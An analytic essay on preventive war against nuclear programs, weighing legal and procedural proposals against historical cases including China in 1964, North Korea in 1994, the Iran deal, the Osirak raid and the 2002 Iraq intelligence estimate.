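The philosopher David Luban develops this second point in *Preventive War* (2004) by asking what would happen if every state had the right to wage preventive war. Two hostile neighbors, each with the beginnings of a nuclear program, could then attack each other because the other might become dangerous. Each would also know that the other was permitted to attack, which would make the other more dangerous now and give each a further reason to strike first. A right meant to remove threats would therefore create them, even between states that would otherwise have left each other alone.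 This could happen even if neither government were wicked or badly informed. A rule against attacking distant threats would remove at least this reason for fear.

Luban nevertheless allows an exception for what he calls rogue states, which are militaristic and have an ideology that favors violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to threaten others. Israel would say that Iran fits this description. The exception is narrower than the one in the 2002 American strategy, but hostile governments tend to describe each other in these terms. Unless somebody other than the attacker decides which states qualify, Luban's general argument against preventive war also applies to this exception.

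An advocate of early strikes can object that Walzer's argument ignores the number of deaths. The Osirak raid reportedly killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. If it had really prevented a nuclear attack on Tel Aviv, few people would call it wrong. In a 2002 essay against invading Iraq, Walzer himself suggested that weapons of mass destruction might have narrowed the moral gap between pre-emption and prevention, and he mentioned Osirak as an attack that people sometimes defend on that ground. But the objection is much weaker for a larger operation. By 19 June 2025, Israeli strikes had killed at least 263 civilians, according to an Iranian organization whose count *Indefensible* cites. Those deaths were certain, whereas only a chain of forecasts supported the claim that the strikes would prevent others.

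### Asking for approval first

If some preventive attacks are justified but governments can't be trusted to pick them out, an obvious solution is to have someone else decide. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Addresses Global Security Issues* reported that after the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, asked a panel of sixteen prominent people to review the rules on using force. In the United Nations' *A more secure world* (2004), the panel accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. It opposed rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51 of the UN Charter. The panel said a state that fears a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize a preventive attack if it is convinced.

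The panel gave the Council five tests. The threat must be serious and clear enough, and stopping it must be the main purpose of the attack. There must be reasonable grounds to think peaceful measures would fail. The force should be the minimum necessary, and the attack should have a reasonable chance of success without doing more harm than inaction would. The panel refused to let individual states apply these tests for themselves to distant threats, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

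The panel argued that if the Council refuses to approve an attack on a threat that isn't imminent, there is by definition still time to negotiate, deter or contain, and to return to the military option later. This is the weakest part of its case. By Begin's account, the chance to bomb Osirak safely would end years before Iraq had a weapon. The panel mentioned this argument, but its answer works only where the chance to attack lasts about as long as the danger takes to develop.

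In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose that a state should present its evidence to the Security Council before attacking and agree to an independent investigation afterwards. If the investigators find that the case for war was unfounded, the attacker faces penalties, such as compensating the victims. If they find that it was sound, states that opposed the attack have to help with the costs. In one version, a state that fails to get the Council's approval can appeal to a coalition of democracies under the same conditions.

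Israel's warning about Iran in 2025 conflicted with the American assessment. Under Buchanan and Keohane's procedure, Israel would have had to tell the Security Council what new weapons work it had found and where, and the United States would have had to explain why it had reached a different conclusion. The Council could have asked Iran to admit inspectors to the suspect sites by a fixed date. If Iran refused and Russia vetoed an attack, Israel could have taken the same evidence to the democracies. After an attack, investigators would have visited the sites and questioned Iranian scientists. If there had been no new weapons work, Israel would have owed Iran compensation.

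Even if the hearing had settled nothing, it would have been valuable for showing whether Israel and the United States disagreed about facts or about how much risk to accept. But it would have taken time, and Cohen and Shany note that Israel's strikes in October 2024 had badly weakened Iran's air defenses, which Iran would eventually repair. A public hearing would also have alerted Iran, which could then have moved its uranium.

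The investigation after an attack would also be difficult. American teams could search freely after the invasion of Iraq because their army occupied the country. An air raid leaves the old government in charge, and it has little reason to admit investigators who might prove its attacker right. Even with full access, investigators can check whether a workshop existed more easily than they can check a forecast, because nobody can observe what a government would have done with a reactor that has been destroyed. Penalties would therefore work much better against governments that invent or exaggerate facts than against those that sincerely expect the worst.

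Michael Doyle, a scholar of international relations, offers standards for deciding whether to attack preventively in *Striking First* (2008). He thinks the Caroline test is too strict and the 2002 American doctrine too loose. He would weigh how many people a threat could kill and how likely it is to materialize. He would also ask whether the response is necessary, proportionate and properly deliberated, and whether the target and the attacker are acting within the law. These standards would distinguish Osirak, a reactor under inspection, from a reactor that a state had hidden in breach of its safeguards obligations. Doyle wants states to go to the Security Council first, but would sometimes let them act if it fails to. In those cases the threatened government would again decide for itself, though with a clearer account of what it has to prove.

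### When a veto blocks the way

The Council can refuse to act against a real danger because a permanent member is protecting a friendly state. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) makes this reply at length, arguing that the Council could and should have dealt with Iran's threats and its arming of groups on Israel's borders, but that hostility to Israel and paralysis at the UN prevented it. Israel then had to wait until an attack that might destroy it was imminent or had already begun. A small country will lose respect for a law that requires this and offers it no protection in return.

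This charge is serious, and the law's clarity does not answer it. The UN panel itself called the veto anachronistic but saw "no practical way" of changing it. Still, the Council's record on Iran is better than the charge implies. Russia and China voted for several rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, and the Council endorsed the nuclear deal in 2015. Its members have disagreed more often about bombing Iran than about whether Iran's nuclear program was a problem.

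A blocked vote does not always mean the system has failed. Threatened states will always see the veto as an obstacle to their safety, but it also obstructs governments with a bad case for war. In early 2003 France threatened to veto a resolution authorizing the invasion of Iraq. The United States and Britain had trouble finding the nine votes they needed even apart from the veto, and withdrew their draft. The weapons they had warned about turned out not to exist.

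The panel suggested a modest way to tell these situations apart. Before a formal vote, members could call for a public show of positions in which a "no" would not count as a veto. If thirteen members supported a strike and only Russia and China opposed it, the threatened state could reasonably say that politics had defeated a good case. If only four supported it, the state could less easily blame the veto. Buchanan and Keohane's coalition of democracies would go further and allow the attack, but it would not be neutral either. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself in June 2025, as Anderson notes, when many international lawyers considered the attack illegal.

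Gill also considers keeping the rule but sometimes excusing those who break it. Governments largely tolerated NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, which the Council had not authorized, and few complained about Al Kibar. Gill would reserve such tolerance for emergencies in which there is virtually no chance of a negotiated settlement and the attacker uses no more force than it needs. He doubts that the bombing of Iran met either condition. An attacker excused in this way still has to explain itself, and its rivals gain no general right to copy it. But a government that expects to be excused will treat the excuse as permission, and Israel has had few reasons since 1981 to expect anything worse than condemnation.

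## The case for inspections, pressure and deterrence

The UN panel, like Buchanan and Keohane, hoped that better procedures would restrain frightened governments. The political scientist Richard Betts doubts this. In his 2003 essay *Striking First*, he writes that he knows of no government that thought it had to go to war but held back because international law forbade it. He thinks anyone who wants fewer preventive wars should argue about whether they work, and he considers preventive war "almost always a bad choice, strategically as well as morally". On this view, a state that fears a rival's weapons program should usually rely on inspections, pressure such as sanctions, and the threat of retaliation, even if the Security Council would let it attack.

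### Why waiting may be safer than it looks

Betts starts from the fact that the harm from starting a war is certain, while the later war that the attacker fears may never come, because leaders die and alliances change. In the early 1950s some senior Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union because they saw Stalin as another Hitler, but he died in 1953.

Betts's best counterexample is Hitler's move into the Rhineland in 1936, when France did nothing as German troops entered a part of Germany that the Treaty of Versailles had closed to them. He accepts that a French attack might have spared Europe the Second World War. But nobody in 1936 thought another war inevitable, while many people in 1950 thought a third world war quite possible, so fear was a bad guide to whether war would come. Still, a government following Betts's advice would also have left Hitler alone. Betts answers that the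 hostile regimes of 2003 had no important allies, so the great powers could contain them together. That is less true now that North Korea has sent troops to fight for Russia.

Betts notes that Saddam Hussein did not use his chemical weapons in the 1991 war after an American warning. He argues that North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1980 and 1990 attacked their neighbors only because Washington had not threatened them beforehand. If so, these leaders could be deterred, but the United States did not make the necessary threat on three occasions in forty years.

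The political scientist Dan Reiter argues in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (2006) that limited strikes generally fail because the attacker doesn't know where all the targets are. An invasion avoids that problem, but at enormous expense. Congress had appropriated $207.5 billion for the Iraq war by 2005, and 2,205 American service members had died by January 2006. Reiter would rather spend such sums on recovering loose bomb material and guarding ports.

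He also thinks people underrate diplomacy. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy expected ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen to twenty-five during the 1970s. There are nine today. Some states that stopped pursuing nuclear weapons might have done so anyway, so we can't credit diplomacy with the whole difference.

Reiter's main proposal is to promise not to invade countries such as North Korea if they make large, real concessions on weapons. Such governments became harder to persuade after 2011, when NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan leader who had agreed in 2003 to give up his weapons programs.

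### China, 1963–64

Kennedy and his advisers dreaded a Chinese bomb because they thought it would weaken the United States in Asia and encourage China's neighbors to build their own. The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* quotes a Pentagon office that wanted planners to think of "a possible 100 million deaths" whenever a serious conflict with China threatened.

Declassified files show that US officials considered attacking China's nuclear program. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) describes a study that the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished in April 1963 on making China accept a nuclear test ban, with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on Chinese weapons plants. In May the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, tried and failed to interest the Soviet ambassador in cooperating against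 China. In September he and Taiwan's intelligence chief agreed to discuss ways of delaying the program. Bundy later wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities because the United States couldn't be sure of destroying them all, China could rebuild, and the political damage would last for years. He also suggested that a nuclear China might behave less recklessly than people feared. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack, though they remained interested in acting jointly with Moscow. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

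American analysts had expected China's first nuclear test to use plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium. Although they had known about the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, they had misjudged its progress. Bombers sent to stop a plutonium program might therefore have hit their targets and left China's uranium route to the bomb intact.

After China's first nuclear test in 1964, President Johnson urged calm. Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, told a CIA visitor that Asians were "disturbed and scared" and asked for the means to destroy China's nuclear plants. Within eight years President Nixon visited Beijing, and Betts writes that Mao had gone "from being a dire threat to a tacit ally".

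This is the best case for waiting, but waiting still did some harm, and nobody in 1964 could have counted on Nixon's trip to China. The officials who feared that nuclear weapons would spread through Asia were partly right. Robert Johnson had warned that a Chinese bomb would give India a reason to build one. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan followed, and by most accounts China gave Pakistan a weapon design.

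### North Korea, 1994

North Korea is the hardest case for this view. It joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted safeguards only in 1992, and inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. It refused a closer inspection and announced that it would leave the treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. The fuel held enough plutonium for perhaps five bombs, and the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the site. William Perry, then defense secretary, later said that the administration was "prepared to risk a war to stop it" (quoted in Fuhrmann).

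Gary Luck, the American general in command in South Korea, expected a raid on North Korea's nuclear program to start a war. "If we pull an Osirak", he said, "they will be coming south." Reiter quotes him in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. In his 2006 study, Reiter also cites a North Korean defector who put the chance of a limited strike turning into general war at about 80 percent, and a 1995 estimate that such a war could kill up to 100,000 Americans and cost $100 billion. Together, these figures imply up to 80,000 expected American deaths from a raid on one site, before counting any Koreans. Both numbers are close to guesses, but even a tenth as many deaths would have been a terrible loss. American planners also worried that North Korea had hidden some of its facilities.

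Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that June, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and the plant that separated plutonium, and inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, the United States promised fuel oil and two new power reactors less suited to making bombs.

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, but North Korea cheated elsewhere. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the North Koreans seemed to admit it. The United States and its partners suspended oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the NPT and resumed work on the nuclear fuel that had been sealed since 1994. On 9 October 2006, six months after Reiter published his case for diplomacy, it tested a nuclear weapon.

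Defenders of the deal say that without it North Korea might have had a hundred weapons by 2002 instead of one or two. The estimate of a hundred depends on North Korea finishing two larger reactors on time, which is doubtful, but the freeze clearly kept its plutonium stock small. Advocates of striking have a strong reply, because North Korea now has dozens of warheads and missiles that can probably reach the United States, and a raid on Yongbyon would be far more dangerous than in 1994. Begin had warned about this kind of lost opportunity to strike.

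Deterrence has held in the twenty years since the test, so waiting has led to far fewer deaths than Luck expected from a war. That could still change within hours if deterrence failed.

### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China was meant to fix the weaknesses of the Korean one by limiting enrichment directly.

Iran agreed that for fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, which is enough for power-station fuel. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent, but most of the work of enrichment comes early, so a state with a large stock of low-enriched uranium has already done much of it. Natural uranium contains only about 7 atoms of the useful isotope in every 1,000. Leaving aside losses along the way, reaching 3.67 percent means removing about 800 of the other 993 atoms. Reaching 60 percent means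 removing all but about 5, and reaching 90 percent means removing only about 4 more.

For that reason the deal also limited how much enriched uranium Iran could keep. Iran had to cut its stock from about 10,000 kilograms to 300, measured as centrifuge feed gas. Those 300 kilograms contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's rule of thumb for one bomb is 25. To make a bomb, Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, with fewer centrifuges. It cut the number installed from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and could enrich with only 5,060 of them. These limits raised breakout time from two or three months to the year negotiators wanted. Iran also filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete.

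The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to these limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups it supported. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to break them in July 2019. It started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, and by June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of that material, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further.

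The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran would only have delayed the problem, as its critics said. Several limits on centrifuges would have loosened by now, and the caps on uranium enrichment and stockpiles would have ended around 2031. But many defenders of bombing also hope for delay, and the deal achieved it without killing anyone and with inspectors in place. Many of those inspectors lost their access after the 2025 attacks.

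The Iran deal failed differently from North Korea's. The United States, the stronger state, broke a promise that Iran was keeping, whereas in Fearon's model it is the rising state that can't be trusted to keep its promise. The deal's collapse therefore doesn't show that the inspections failed. But it is a serious problem for anyone who proposes another agreement, because any later Iranian government has to ask whether the United States would still honor it after the next election.

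### Counting the attacks

Fuhrmann and Kreps count an attack that never happened as seriously considered if, for example, a leader authorized it, asked another country for help, or argued for it in private. Fuhrmann lists several that few people remember. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. In the 1980s, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute.

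Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks, or plans for them, were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies were far apart. The estimated effect of past violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore very probably matters, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Fox and colleagues got the same result when they reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code, but they did not test whether it holds under other reasonable methods.

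Their finding that the prospect of retaliation doesn't deter attackers is hard to reconcile with the Korean case, where fear of a general war was a major consideration. The discrepancy may be partly due to how attacks are counted. When considered attacks count the same as actual ones, a government that plans a strike and then decides against it is recorded the same way as one that goes ahead.

In a second study, published in 2011, the two scholars examined whether attacks work, using sixteen attacks between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars. The peacetime raids delayed the target's program only modestly. The wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or planners didn't know where the important plants were. Fuhrmann and Kreps explain in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) that Israel succeeded against Iraq and Syria partly because each had concentrated its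 facilities in one place. The raids that delayed a program also came long before any weapon was near. That supports Begin's argument about timing, but such early attacks are the hardest to justify legally.

The evidence for these results is thin. Israel carried out the only two peacetime raids up to 2007, Osirak and Al Kibar. If such raids worked only half the time, both would still succeed one time in four. The cases also influence each other, since governments learn from earlier raids. Nobody can observe how fast a bombed program would have moved if left alone. The scholars' 2012 forecast shows both the limits and the value of this research. They thought an attack on Iran unlikely because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged direct strikes in 2024, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear plants the next year, which is roughly what the theory would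 predict.

The decision may also depend on who is in office. The political scientist Rachel Whitlark, in an article reviewed by ISSF, argues that leaders take office with fixed beliefs about how dangerous nuclear proliferation is. The China case fits her argument, since Kennedy pushed for military options and interest in them faded under Johnson.

### If a government is determined to cheat

Advocates of preventive strikes say that inspections work only on governments that don't mind being inspected, and they have good examples. Iraq ran a secret enrichment program through the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. An Iranian opposition group publicly exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002.

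Both failures happened under weak rules. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA wrote a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states give inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. The 2015 deal added monitoring of Iran's uranium mines and centrifuge workshops. Iran could still have built a secret plant, but it would also have needed secret supplies of uranium and centrifuges, and inspectors would have had to find only one of the three.

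Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for other governments to respond. If a state needs a year to produce enough material for a bomb and inspectors discover the cheating after four months, governments have eight months to act. If it needs only a week, even excellent inspectors may not report the cheating until the material has already left the facility. Inspections can't make up for a large stockpile, so limits on nuclear material matter as much as inspectors' access.

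Inspectors caught North Korea cheating in 1992, but the United States had no response that it was willing to carry out. Inspections therefore need some threat behind them, and Betts and Reiter's case is weaker if nobody believes that threat. Sanctions can supply part of that threat, as they did in Iraq in the 1990s, but a government that cares more about the bomb than about its economy may accept them.

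Several kinds of evidence could narrow this dispute. A state that built a bomb while accepting tight limits and the IAEA's wider powers would seriously weaken the case for inspections. None has done so yet, although few states that badly wanted a bomb have accepted those terms. A new nuclear state that used its weapon despite a clear threat of retaliation would similarly weaken the case for deterrence. Advocates of striking need to show that bombing delays a program for longer than inspections would have, which requires evidence from inside the program before and after the attack. Such evidence exists for Osirak because several Iraqi scientists later described their work.

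## Do strikes slow a weapons program? Osirak, 1981

The Iraqi scientists who have described their work disagree about whether Iraq had a weapons program before Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981. Khidhir Hamza says that Saddam Hussein ordered his scientists in December 1979 to break Iraq's treaty promises and build a bomb. Imad Khadduri says that the weapons program began only after the bombing. Reiter, who compared their accounts, thinks Khadduri probably overstates his case. Hamza's account is also open to doubt, because a former weapons inspector who once wrote an article with him later decided that he had started to exaggerate.

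Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on several new Iraqi sources and reached a conclusion closer to Khadduri's. She concludes that the attack "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. According to a summary of her article by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons before the raid, though without much organization or dedication.

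### What the reactor could have produced

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, and in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor instead. The original request suggests that someone in the Iraqi government wanted plutonium. An Israeli book that Reiter cites also quotes Saddam as publicly calling the French purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". If the quotation is genuine, it contradicts a British official's finding that Saddam had always called the program peaceful.

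Osirak was not well suited to producing plutonium. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and the fuel France had promised was 93 percent uranium-235, so it contained very little uranium-238. Iraq would have had to load natural uranium into empty positions in the core or surround the core with a "blanket" of it.

Estimates of the yield vary tenfold. *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, gives the lowest and highest figures below, one for each method. The other three come from *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997). The last column shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 5 kilograms, the amount Reiter says a very sophisticated small bomb requires. A first Iraqi bomb would probably have needed more.

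| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, uranium in empty core positions | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | at most 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French, unofficial | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| *The Iraqi Nuclear Program*, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |

These figures assume nobody intervened. But French technicians were due to stay at the reactor until 1989, and IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks. Reiter reports that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving heavy, radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The blanket would have been easy to see. The CIA thought running the reactor hard enough to use it would have taken about six loads of French fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France could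 then have stopped deliveries. Shortly after the raid, the Congressional Research Service estimated that Iraq would most likely have needed ten to thirty years to make enough plutonium for a single warhead, even if it had evaded every inspection.

The fuel was a more direct danger because it was highly enriched uranium, which Iraq could have put straight into a bomb. France delivered about 12 kilograms in 1980. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (Daragahi, 2021) describes declassified cables in which a French official told American diplomats in July 1980 that France was irradiating the fuel before shipping it, without the Iraqis' knowledge. The official said this made the fuel useless for weapons. Irradiated fuel is dangerous to handle and harder to process, but it still contains most of its uranium-235.

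### Israel's assessment and the two raids

Israeli ministers said in *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), a government statement issued two days after the raid, that they had learned from sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" that the reactor was designed to produce atomic bombs. Daragahi reports that when Washington asked for specific intelligence, Israel offered only vague worst-case scenarios. American officials could find no evidence of the secret bunker that Israelis said lay beneath the reactor.

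The Americans had been worried as well. The CIA's *Iraq's Nuclear Interests, Programs, and Options* (1979), an interagency memorandum, found no hard evidence that Iraq had decided to acquire nuclear weapons, but the analysts thought it had at least decided to put itself in a position to do so. They judged that Iraq could not secretly make plutonium in the French reactors. If it openly broke its safeguards agreement and seized the French fuel, it might have a bomb as early as 1981, though 1983 or 1984 was more likely. They expected it to wait until the late 1980s.

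Begin's worst case was therefore not absurd, given what the Americans knew in 1979. By the summer of 1980, the Americans also knew about the irradiated fuel. The National Security Archive's history of the raid, reprinted in Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), leaves open whether France told the Israelis about it. If it did not, Israel planned the attack believing the reactor was more dangerous than it was.

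Israel had already tried sabotage. In April 1979 its agents blew up the reactor's core structures in France before they could be shipped. Israeli agents may also have killed three engineers who worked for the Iraqi program.

Iran was the first to attack the site itself. On 30 September 1980, eight days into its war with Iraq, four Iranian Phantom jets crossed the border and two turned off to bomb the nuclear center. The CIA reported the next day that the jets had hit "only secondary buildings", according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2012). Most of the roughly 400 French staff left, and work on the reactor stopped until some of them returned in February 1981.

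The Iranian raid also interrupted safeguards. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the building was unsafe. Critics of the inspections later cited this to show how easily Iraq could block them. They had a point, but the bombing had given Iraq its excuse, a few French technicians had stayed and could get to the fuel, and the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

The Israeli raid on 7 June 1981 lasted less than two minutes. Eight F-16s destroyed the reactor vessel and control room, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. According to the CIA's 1983 assessment, many of the components below ground suffered little or no damage.

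### The secret program, 1981 to 1991

Iraq's best nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, had been in detention since 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. Saddam released him after the raid, in September 1981 by Reiter's account. The physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the ruined reactor in 1982, dated the release to early July, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's "Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program". Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent and that the goal was now to build one in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq worked on a weapon elsewhere.

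Iraq also looked for a replacement reactor, but its talks with France broke down in 1984. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the CIA's chief weapons investigator in Iraq after 2003, who attributed the secret enrichment program both to the raid and to Iraq's failure to rebuild.

Reiter says that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The staff figure has some support, since the CIA told Congress in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. The spending figure is much less certain. Albright says the enrichment work, by far the largest part of the program he describes, cost "more than $1 billion". That could mean well over $1 billion, but the $10 billion figure needs better evidence.

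Iraq put most of its early effort into electromagnetic separation. In this method, a machine fires a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter atoms curve more tightly and land in a separate collector. The United States had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology, and export controls did not cover the main equipment. The method suited Iraq, which had to work in secret with inexperienced engineers.

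The separator program also worked badly. Iraq planned to install 70 large separators at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, but had installed only eight by January 1991. In their best month, those eight produced about 5 percent of their design output. Iraq declared that all its machines together had produced about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, at average enrichments of 7 percent at one site and 4 percent at the other. That material contained roughly 75 grams of uranium-235, compared with the 14 kilograms in the first batch of weapons-grade material that Iraq wanted.

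From 1988, German experts helped a rival Iraqi team build centrifuges, and this work went better. By August 1990 the team had one working centrifuge and plans for a thousand. Jafar thought they would be ready by 1993 or 1994. Reiter cites Albright's estimate that the two methods together would have given Iraq enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Saddam's government ordered scientists to extract the highly enriched uranium from Iraq's safeguarded reactor fuel, including the fuel France had delivered, and to build a bomb within six months. They were several months behind schedule when American and allied bombing stopped them in January 1991. Albright thinks they probably would not have finished even a crude device before that summer or the end of the year, and that a missile warhead would have taken much longer. After the war, inspectors with new powers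 uncovered most of the enrichment program, but they learned of the 1990 crash effort only when Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995.

Braut-Hegghammer writes that ten years after the raid, Iraq "stood on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability." That seems fair if it means one improvised bomb made from stolen reactor fuel, but Iraq was still several years from being able to make bombs steadily from its own uranium.

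American intelligence had missed nearly all of this. In 1983 the CIA saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq. It expected Iraq to depend on a foreign reactor for its bomb material, so it watched the plutonium route while Iraq worked on uranium. American analysts had made a similar mistake with China in 1964. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing nuclear plants can create a false sense of security, and Iraq in the 1980s is a good example.

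### An Iraq that was never struck

On one reading, the raid made Iraq pursue nuclear weapons with a determination it had lacked before. The timing supports this, since within about six months Saddam had freed Jafar, put him to work on a bomb and formally decided to enrich uranium. Jafar later told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack. Already in August 1981, the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the raid had set Iraq back temporarily but might have "heightened Iraq's interest" in nuclear weapons.

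This reading assumes that Iraq would have kept drifting without the raid, which is plausible for a year or two but doubtful for a decade. Iraq was fighting a long war with Iran and believed that Israel had the bomb. Its scientists had worked on problems related to electromagnetic separation in the 1970s and were comparing enrichment methods before the raid. In 1979, the American analysts had predicted that Iraq would favor a secret weapons effort at a measured pace. Jafar also has a reason to blame the raid, because a program that Israel provoked sounds more defensive than one that Saddam wanted anyway. The raid probably made the secret program start earlier and grow much bigger, but Iraq might well have started one without it.

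Defenders of the raid say that it closed off Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb and delayed the program by crucial years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that it delayed Saddam just long enough for the 1991 war to end the program. Jeremy Tamsett, who makes the fullest case for the raid, argues that enrichment proved too hard for Iraq and that its failure to build a bomb by 1991 shows that the strike worked.

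Tamsett has to assume that Osirak would have produced the plutonium. He puts its output at 25 kilograms a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Iraq would also have had to deceive the French and the IAEA, or expel them and do without French fuel. Reiter adds that Iraq had not worked out how to design a bomb by 1991, so it would have had no weapon by then whichever material it used.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided in 1988 to build weapons, because it expected to have enriched uranium within a few years. If Iraq had been accumulating plutonium in 1984, the designers might have started earlier.

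A better argument for the raid is that it limited how much French fuel Saddam could seize without having to fool inspectors. France had planned six fuel deliveries, totaling about 72 kilograms, and made only one before the bombing. In 1990 Saddam was ready to seize safeguarded fuel, which American analysts had thought he would do only as a last resort. With a working reactor, he might have had twice as much French fuel to seize, since the contract reportedly allowed two loads in Iraq at a time. However, France had developed a low-enriched fuel that is useless in a bomb and wanted Iraq to take it. Reiter thinks France might have insisted on this even without the raid. But the CIA noted in 1983 that France didn't want to damage relations with a major oil supplier.

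The years of delay that the raid may have caused also mattered only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost. If he had not invaded before 1995, people would probably remember the Osirak raid as the reason Iraq got the bomb.

Iraqi records from before June 1981 could settle part of this. A written order to divert plutonium, a plan for deceiving the cameras or a budget for an enrichment plant would show that Israel had struck a real weapons program, and would undercut Braut-Hegghammer's main finding. If the records were reasonably complete and contained no such documents, Hamza's story of the 1979 order would be hard to believe. French files might show whether the government had decided before the bombing to insist on the safer fuel, but not whether it would have cut off Iraq, a customer that also supplied it with oil.

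## Can warnings of hidden weapons be trusted? Iraq, 2003

After the 1991 war, inspections in Iraq showed American analysts how much of its nuclear program they had missed. In 2002 they made the opposite mistake and warned of weapons programs that Iraq had given up. Most foreign intelligence services agreed, and the United States and Britain made this warning their main public reason for invading Iraq in March 2003.

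### The October 2002 estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate sets out what the American intelligence agencies jointly believe and where they disagree. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, members of Congress requested one on Iraq's weapons in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The Bush administration had not asked for one. The agencies finished the estimate in about three weeks.

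The resulting estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), gave a confidence level for each main judgment. After the invasion, the United States sent a large team, the Iraq Survey Group, to search for the weapons. The table compares the estimate with the group's findings, as summarized in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 presidential commission report. Former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman led the commission.

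| Judgment in October 2002 | Confidence | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons, and missiles that exceed UN range limits | High | No biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones; the missiles were real |
| Iraq is continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs and expanding some of them | High | Only the missile program was active |
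| The agencies are failing to detect parts of these programs | High | Apart from the missiles, there was little to detect |
| Iraq has no nuclear weapon but is likely to have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear program after 1991 |
| When Saddam would use such weapons, and whether he would share them with al-Qaeda | Low | He had none to use or share |

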